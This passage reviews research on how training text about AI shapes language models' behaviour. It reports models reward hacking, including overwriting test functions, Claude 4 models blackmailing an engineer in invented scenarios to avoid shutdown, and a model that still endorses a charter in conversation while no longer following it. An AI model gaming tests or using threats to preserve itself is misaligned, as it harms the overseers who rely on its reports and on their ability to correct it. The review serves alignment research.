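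Further training on the first set raised the hacking rate of the largest model from 4.7% to 9.1%, and training on the second lowered it to 3.5%. The rate for Claude Haiku, a smaller model, rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. One of the other models did not hack more often after the first set. Realistic later training removed the worst behaviour, such as overwriting the test function, and left only small differences in milder kinds of hacking.

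The share of answers in which the largest model reasoned about getting reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after training on the documents in favour of hacking, and to 2.2% after training on the documents against it. Hu, Wright and colleagues think the second increase happened because some of the documents against hacking said that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. A writer who wants a model to care about users should perhaps not give reward as the reason.

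In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added invented stories, news reports and papers, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems faced a dangerous choice. The AI systems chose badly in the text added for one model and well in the text added for the other. For another model, they filtered out most text about AI, along with text about other intelligent machines and creatures that behave badly. They then gave the models thousands of questions, each with one acceptable and one harmful option. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option.

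| Pretraining text | Questions the documents were written around | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, which did not change answers to questions outside their subject. After identical later training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful option 9% of the time, while the model trained on ordinary text chose it 34% of the time. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

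In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers then used the same documents on a more capable model, the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, a second on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions like Tice's, the copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. In conversations, the copies trained on either kind of document scored as well as or better than the copy trained on neither. The three copies did not differ significantly on average when working as agents. OpenAI's researchers suspect that the documents helped by making the subject of alignment more prominent, however the AI in them behaved. If so, a text's topic may matter more than how it portrays AI.

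### Descriptions that later training overrides

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how easily later examples can undo what a model learns from documents in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens describing dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the choice that followed the charter also made the most money. When following the charter later meant making less money, the model followed it 90% of the time.

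The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with decisions that put profit first. After training on the altered set, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so questions about its principles would not have revealed the change in its behavior.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny trained a model on 56,000 documents they had written, about 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described hacking favorably, even under hostile questioning. But when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had not trained on the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Putting much the same message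 in the prompt had prevented hacking from leading to wider misalignment.

Jose and Stastny think the documents could not override an association already formed in pretraining and may have strengthened it. To check that documents could affect later learning, they wrote another set linking hackers with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, a link the model didn't already have. The model trained on this set did favour such judgements after learning to hack. New associations therefore seem easier to create than old ones are to remove, though the evidence comes from one model and one set of tasks.

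### Teaching reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used documents and examples to correct a fault in its models. In invented scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced similar temptations and did nothing wrong. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses in the examples also discussed the values behind the decision, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

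In another set of examples, a user had an ethical problem and the model gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, as did 85 million tokens of the temptation scenarios. A model had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, so most of the benefit came from the content of the answers rather than the subject.

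The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described an AI's inner life in thoroughly human terms, such as having healthy boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. They applied the comparison between training and upbringing to the training material itself, which seems to have been useful. But the result doesn't show that the human terms caused the improvement, because Kutasov and colleagues did not test the same stories in plainer language. They say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

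They found that the benefits of documents and good examples lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. In a related project, Anthropic researchers found that adding 41 million tokens of documents before fine-tuning improved results at every amount of fine-tuning tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. These results are more encouraging than those of Baines and OpenAI, perhaps because Anthropic's later training mostly encouraged the same behavior as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack when its training tasks reward hacking.

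### How much text it takes

All of these researchers chose the text, repeated its message thousands of times and usually placed it late in training, which is not how ordinary writing about AI reaches a model. Tice and colleagues used a share of one per cent. In Olmo 3's main pretraining run, that would be 55 billion tokens, or about 42 million thousand-word blog posts at roughly 1,300 tokens each, all with much the same message. Nobody has measured what share of pretraining text compares training to schooling, upbringing or self-improvement, but it is surely far smaller than one per cent.

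The closest evidence on ordinary text comes from a model that Tice and colleagues pretrained after filtering out most writing about AI. This model chose the harmful option less often, so existing text about AI probably affects a model before its later training. But the filter removed science fiction, safety research and news together, over 9% of the pretraining data, so the experiment can't show whether a phrase like "the model learned to code" had any effect. That phrase also contains much less information about how an AI behaves than a story about a murderous computer does.

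A more serious possibility is that metaphors affect models through text that developers deliberately train on. In Claude's constitution, for example, a comparison with parents and children could affect the model whether or not it describes training accurately. Researchers could test this cheaply by rewriting a set of documents like Hu and Wright's in three ways. One version would say that Claude wants reward, another that Claude has learned its lessons well, and a third that training made high-scoring outputs more common, with every other claim the same. If copies of a model trained on the three versions reward-hacked at different rates over several runs, the wording would be the cause.
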